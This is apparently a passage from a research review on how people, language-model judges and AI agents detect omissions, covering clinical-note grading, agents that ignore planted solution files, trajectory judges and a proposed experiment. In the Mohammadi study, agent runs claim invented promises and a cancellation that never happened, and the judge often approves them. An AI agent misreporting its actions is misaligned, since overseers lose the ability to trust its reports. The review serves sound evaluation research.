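| Single prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt found more omissions than the pipeline at about a tenth of the cost, but a reader can't tell from a low score what is wrong. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, which a doctor can check in seconds. It is worse at detecting added content, because an invented symptom doesn't remove any real fact from the note.

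Both methods still miss most omissions. If half of all notes had an omission, about 90 percent of the notes the pipeline flagged would have one, and about 86 percent of those the single prompt flagged. But so would 44 percent of the notes the pipeline passed and 40 percent of those the single prompt passed. A flag is therefore worth acting on, but a pass is only weak evidence that the note is complete.

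The list of facts explains only part of the improvement. In a smaller set of notes, the plain judge had a paired discrimination of 0.570 on omissions. Giving it the pipeline's list but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. Giving the plain judge both the list and ample room to reason raised it only to 0.699.

How the verdicts are combined also affects how many omissions are caught. If a note should contain 38 facts and one is missing, its coverage falls by less than 3 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from the small gaps in any note. In the smaller set, flagging notes with low coverage caught 7.6 percent of omissions at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2.1 percent of complete notes. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6 percent at the same false alarm rate.

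Grading by importance makes this rule possible. Fox and colleagues also tried a cruder method that took about 62 facts from each transcript and flagged any note that did not cover them all. It flagged 98.7 percent of the complete notes, because doctors don't write down everything a patient mentions.

One objection is that the researchers built the test much as the pipeline works, by listing the facts in each transcript, so the pipeline may simply reflect their idea of what a note should contain. In reply, they cite ten notes on which the pipeline and the best plain judge disagreed. A physician who didn't know which judgment came from which judge agreed with the pipeline on all ten. This is somewhat reassuring, but the physician was one of the authors, and ten selected disagreements are a small sample.

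The better evidence comes from real notes by commercial scribes. Fox and colleagues used 87 notes in which a panel of models had verified an omission and 174 in which it had verified no error. With its original rule, the pipeline flagged 51.7 percent of the first group and 22.4 percent of the second. The single prompt flagged 85.1 and 44.2 percent. Some apparent false alarms may have been omissions the panel missed, but a clinic could not use either method with these settings. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2 percent of the first group and 5.2 percent of the second.

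In 34 of the 45 cases where the pipeline flagged a real note with a verified omission, it identified the same missing fact as the panel, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

In 57 notes, a fact was missing from its proper place but restated elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four. It is debatable whether they should have been flagged. The fact is still in the note, but a doctor who looks only under the usual heading will not see it.

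### Whether people miss omissions too

Fox and colleagues suggest that the difference between omissions and other errors may be unique to machines. They cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the same study, reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous messages on average.

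Park, Deng and colleagues found the opposite in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025). They showed each of 800 online participants a picture and a short scenario, along with a model's moral judgement and its written reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, while some skipped an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

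| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Step missing | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

When the reasoning was sound, 15.5 percent of people still reported an error. Subtracting that rate from the detection rates leaves 24 percentage points for missing steps and more than 50 for the other two flaws. Missing steps were also the hardest flaw for language models to detect in the same task.

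The question may have exaggerated the difference, because someone who noticed a missing step could reasonably say that the reasoning was incomplete but contained no factual or logical error. Asking whether anything important was missing might have produced a higher figure.

The two studies' results may also differ because their participants knew different things. A physician who reads a message about chest pain already has an idea of what it should contain, including when to call an ambulance, and can check the message against it, much as the pipeline checks a note against its list of facts. Park and colleagues' participants had the picture and the scenario, but no similar idea of which steps a moral argument should include.

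The physicians also missed most errors of both kinds, which left less room for a difference to appear. Fox and colleagues call the comparison only indicative, because it involves a different task and they tested no people themselves. Given Park and colleagues' larger study, people probably also find omissions harder, except perhaps when they have a clear expectation of what should be there.

### Checking against a list that nobody has written

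The remedy for clinical notes works because the transcript contains everything the judge needs to look for. Listing 38 facts from a consultation takes careful reading but no invention. Each fact then becomes a candidate, and the judge only has to check whether it is in the note.

The same method could catch some of the manager's mistakes. Suppose a mechanic had told her on a recorded call that a local workshop repaired such machines. A model could list what she learned from the call, compare it with her written analysis, and report that she never followed up on the workshop. In the original example, nobody mentioned the workshop and the file contains two offers for new machines, so a list of its contents would not include a repair.

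A reviewer would need to get the list from somewhere else. She could use a checklist like NASUCA's, combine ideas from many people, as Gettys did, or ask a language model for alternatives. Any of these might turn up the repair, and she could then easily check whether the manager had considered it. But the list includes only what a person or model has thought of, so it may leave out the repair too, and the purchase would then pass review. Without any list, the reviewer has to rely on her own search, and Gettys's students greatly underestimated how much their own searches had missed.

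Making the list longer has a drawback, as the crude method with 62 facts showed. A model could easily suggest 60 things to do about a broken machine, but no sensible manager would have considered them all, so the reviewer would have to know which omissions mattered. The pipeline can grade an allergy as critical before it reads a clinical note, whereas someone reviewing a purchase has to value each option before she knows whether leaving it out mattered.

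Checking whether an item is present is therefore a weaker test of a decision than of a note. A note that omits a critical allergy is deficient, but the manager may still have made the best choice even if her analysis omits the repair, because the machine might have been beyond repair.

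## Agents that miss a better action, and the judges who grade them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, running commands or using other software and reading the results before it chooses its next action. At any step it can overlook a better action. Researchers control what an agent sees, so they can test what it does when a better option is visible but nobody points it out.

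### Solutions left in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues added complete solutions to three existing tests. Terminal-Bench sets tasks on a computer's command line, SWE-Bench Verified asks for fixes to real software, and AppWorld involves everyday jobs such as sending messages through simulated apps. In the first two, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was a command listed on the help page as returning the complete solution to the task.

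The table gives the range across three models.

| Test | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw the help page in 97.5 percent of its AppWorld runs but used the command in 0.5 percent. It completed 43.1 percent of the tasks, compared with 40.5 percent when there was no solution to find. A more explicit file name made no difference on SWE-Bench, where the agent opened a file whose name included "READ THIS FIRST" in 7 percent of runs.

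An agent might have good reason to leave such a file alone, since it could be a trap. To check this, Engländer and colleagues took the runs in which two of the models had seen the solution but not used it. They had one of those two models, GLM-4.7, read what the agent wrote in the three turns after each sighting. They found no case in which the agent rejected the solution as suspicious, and it said it preferred its own approach in at most 4.9 percent of these runs. In more than 96 percent of these runs on SWE-Bench, the agent never mentioned the solution. The Terminal-Bench results were less clear, because gpt-oss-120b mentioned the file in about half of these runs, usually without planning to open it.

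An agent's written reasoning can leave out a motive, so this check is not conclusive. The researchers' interventions provide stronger evidence. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b normally used the solution in 37 percent of runs. This rose to 53 percent when the researchers asked it, at the moment of discovery, whether anything it had seen might be relevant, and to 95 percent when they told it in the task to run the file. So it was able and willing to use the solution, and in some runs a general reminder was enough. Letting it reason longer also helped, which would be odd if it had been avoiding the file on purpose. All three models date from 2025, and newer agents may notice more.

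A decision maker can therefore see an option without comparing it with the current plan. When an experimenter asks a judge which of two options is better, the judge learns from the question that the second option is worth considering. These agents got no such hint, and neither would a manager who drove past the workshop every morning.

Agents can also fail at later stages. In the puzzles of *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), an agent can go back in time and change an event only if it hasn't already read about the outcome. In one case, Anthropic's Haiku model worked out that acting at once had a 60 percent chance of success and that looking at a certain photo first might doom the task. It had enough information to compare the two options but didn't, and it looked at the photo first, which cut its chances to 30 percent.

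In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), models correctly called the results from a failing search tool useless 97 to 100 percent of the time when asked, but they kept searching. Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering straight away at 595 points, but it did so at only 32 of them. These were small models, but the result suggests that researchers should not infer what a model can judge from what it does as an agent, and that they have to ask it to learn whether it can detect a missed option.

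### Faults that a judge could not have seen

Companies often use a model judge to grade agents' work. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested such judges on a simulated customer-support desk with a written procedure for refunds. A scripted agent that always followed the procedure produced 100 correct runs. A program then made 300 faulty runs, each time by changing one step of a correct run, so Mohammadi knew the exact error in each faulty run and which correct run to compare it with.

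By these definitions, two of the six faults are omissions, three are commissions, and one combines the two. The last column shows how many of each a judge caught when it saw every step and was told to check each one.

| Fault | Type | Caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a refund without checking eligibility | Omission | 50 |
| Stopping before the case is settled | Omission | 48 |
| Looking up the order again instead of reading the policy | Both | 50 |
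| Looking up the policy for an invented product code | Commission | 50 |
| Refunding an unauthorised amount | Commission | 50 |
| Adding an invented promise to the reply | Commission | 9 |

Mohammadi also gave the same 14-billion-parameter model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the faults (all except stopping early and the invented promise) leave the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have detected them. It still flagged 34 to 76 percent of them, depending on the fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, including 13 of 17 ordinary full-price refunds. Without the correct runs for comparison, the judge would have appeared moderately skilled.

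Mohammadi calculates paired discrimination as the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of matching correct runs that it flags. A judge that cannot tell them apart scores zero on this measure, compared with 0.5 on the one used in the study of clinical notes. The judge that saw only the reply scored exactly zero on these four faults. When Mohammadi later ran the same prompt on newer software, the judge flagged only 20 to 26 percent of the runs with these faults and again scored zero.

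Letting the judge see every step made a large difference, and so did its instructions. On the same four faults, it scored +1.00 when told to check each step and +0.69 when told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. In the second case, like the agents that scrolled past a solution, it did not always use the evidence it could see. It still caught every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups.

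Omissions were easy to catch here, although they were hard to catch in clinical notes. This is probably because the judge's prompt included the procedure, which lists every step the agent should take. A judge told to go through that list works much like one that checks a clinical note fact by fact. The hardest fault to catch was a commission, because the judge rarely compared promises in the reply with what the agent had done. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record, and the judge approved it. Omissions are therefore not always harder to detect than commissions, and much depends on whether the judge has a reference to check against and is told to use it.

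The near-perfect scores probably overstate the judge's accuracy. Mohammadi also had a language model handle 60 cases, and a rule-based checker flagged 13 of them, all for stopping too early. The judge caught six of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 artificial early stops in a rerun. The seven it missed ended with replies that read as if the case were resolved. These results all come from one support desk, and the fault-detection figures come from one judge model. An 8-billion-parameter model flagged nearly everything, right or wrong. The test also has no case in which an agent follows the procedure correctly but misses something better.

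Some tests of judges cannot reveal omissions. For *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed the errors that model judges flagged in agents' runs. The reviewers agreed with the strongest judge about the location of an error roughly 88 percent of the time. But to save effort, they reviewed only runs in which at least one judge had flagged an error, so the figure does not measure how many errors every judge missed.

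### Medical advice graded against a list of actions

A doctor asking for advice about a patient usually has many possible actions and no set procedure to follow. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 100 cases based on real questions doctors had asked specialists. Following the models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the model. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions.

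To count omissions, the researchers needed a list of actions each system could have recommended. Eight language models proposed 17,278 actions, good and bad. A physician, with help from two models, merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions, about 42 per case. Physicians checked that each action was plausible, and three of them independently rated it from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counted as an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower as a commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

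The experts therefore rated a list of actions that came mostly from models. This is sensible because rating 42 actions is much easier than thinking of them all. But an action that none of the eight models generated may not be on the list, in which case no system would lose marks for missing it.

The 80 percent figure shows that a reviewer who looked only for bad recommendations would have missed most of the potential for severe harm. It doesn't show that models are four times worse at avoiding omissions than commissions, because a system that recommends very little will make mostly omissions. A system that recommended nothing would make only omissions, and could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases. The automated grader was also strict, and often counted an action as omitted if the advice implied it without stating it.

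Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for these cases, sometimes with help from GPT-5.4. Those with access to it did better, but they often left out good recommendations it had given them. If they had adopted everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the assistant's. This resembles the agents' failure to use solutions, except that the physicians may have considered a suggestion and rejected it, or thought it too obvious to write down.

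*AutoBuddy* (2026) tests agents that have to notice for themselves what needs doing in a simulated workplace, and compares the tasks they open with a list of real ones. Of 907 tasks that agents missed, 732 came on days when the agent had found other tasks. Someone looking at the agent's work on those days would have seen it busy with other things.

Even a judge given the right answer may not count an omission. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) had two models score answers to medical questions against a reference answer. One followed a detailed protocol and found harmful omissions in 551 answers. The other used a simpler scoring guide and gave 477 of those answers a perfect score for omissions. Gringras blames the guide, which treats a refusal leniently if it refers the patient to help. Physicians who used the same guide agreed with the second model about as well as they agreed with each other.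 Showing a judge the missing action cannot resolve this disagreement, because the two scorers differed on what should count as an omission.

### Experiments that come close to a direct test

The firm's owner would want to ask a judge whether the manager overlooked a better action. A search of recent papers found no experiment in which a model judge is asked this about an agent's decisions, both with and without being shown the better action.

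The closest study, *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), used the same models to choose actions and to judge them. In one of its simulated household tasks, an agent has to put a heated mug on a table and is standing at the table with a cold one. The researchers collected 116 situations like this and asked models to choose from a list of available actions. A model called JEV gave a probability of 64 percent to putting the object down and only 15 percent to steps towards heating, cleaning or cooling it. When the goal no longer mentioned the table, the probability of those steps rose to 78 percent. JEV could recognize the right step, but it favored putting the object down when the goal mentioned where the object should go.

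As a judge, JEV rated how much an action had helped, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave the first actions of runs that later succeeded an average rating of 0.41 when it saw the run only up to that point, and 0.59 when it also saw the rest. Hindsight evidently helped, but a fair reviewer of the manager's decision would have to judge without it. Liu and colleagues asked only about actions that agents had taken, not about better ones they had missed.

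Other researchers ask judges to find where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned failure into success. Its best method, using models that are now old, found that exact step only 14.2 percent of the time. Some judges also received the correct final answer, but none received the correct action. *DeFA* (2026) comes closer to the owner's question by having a judge assess whether a correct alternative was feasible at a suspect step.

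Both studies use only failed runs, so the judge starts with the information that something went wrong, and the researchers cannot measure how often it would wrongly fault a good decision. Neither study would have included the manager's purchase, because the new machine worked.

### How to run the missing experiment

A direct test needs a mix of decisions that succeeded but could have been better and decisions that were already the best available. Planning problems can supply both. *LexiCon* (2025) generates problems with a known lowest cost and labels each plan as invalid, valid but above the lowest cost, or optimal. Agents often produce plans that work but cost more than necessary. In *CostBench* (2025), Qwen3-32B completed 91 percent of its tasks but followed the lowest-cost route exactly in only 34 percent.

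Each problem should come in two versions, with the same plan being best in one but not the other. For the manager's purchase, one file could describe a worn bearing and the other a cracked frame that nobody can repair. Neither file would mention repairs, and the purchase would be identical in both, so a judge could not score well by looking only at the decision.

The judge would then face the same decisions under four conditions, each in a new conversation:

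| Condition | What the judge sees | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The problem, the chosen plan and an alternative | Say which plan is better |
| Alternative in the file | The same, with the alternative buried among other documents | Say whether a better plan was available |
| Detection | The problem and the chosen plan | Say whether a better plan was available |
| Generation | The problem and the chosen plan | Produce a better plan or say that none exists |

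Because some agents ignored solutions, the second condition would test how much of the benefit of supplying an option comes from pointing it out. In the comparison condition, some alternatives should look cheaper but break a rule, so that the judge can't succeed just by adding up costs. When the chosen plan is already the best, the alternative should be worse.

Suppose there are 100 problems, each with one plan that can be improved and one that cannot. In the detection condition, the judge reports that a better plan exists for 70 of the improvable plans and 45 of the others. In the generation condition, it finds a better plan for 40 of the improvable plans. Detection looks easier than generation if we compare 70 with 40, but harder if we first subtract the 45 false alarms from the 70, which leaves 25.

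The 60 problems for which the judge could not find a better plan are more informative. Suppose it flagged 35 of those plans in the detection condition, and 27 of the same 60 in the versions where they were already the best. The difference of eight, or 13 percentage points, would be evidence that the judge can detect a better option without being able to generate one, though with only 60 pairs, a difference this small could easily be luck. The judge should have several attempts at generating each plan, since one failure does not show that it can't. Repeating the generation condition with a warning that a better plan exists would also be worthwhile. If the judge then found many more, it had probably stopped searching too early before, as Bond and colleagues' students seem to have done.

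Decisions in messier environments are harder to study because nobody knows the best option in advance. Researchers can sometimes prove that a better action existed by trying it. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run with alternatives that a model suggests, reruns everything after it, and attributes the failure to that step if any alternative leads to success. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that such reruns are necessary because reading a transcript cannot distinguish the causes of a failure from events that merely accompanied it. Researchers also need to rerun the original step, because an agent that fails once may succeed the next time without any change.

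But reruns test only the alternatives that somebody suggested. If they all fail, an untried one might still have worked, so a judge who said a better action existed may have been right. Researchers could therefore use realistic decisions to measure how often judges notice a missed option, but to measure how often judges claim a better option when none exists, they would need problems small enough to prove which action is best.
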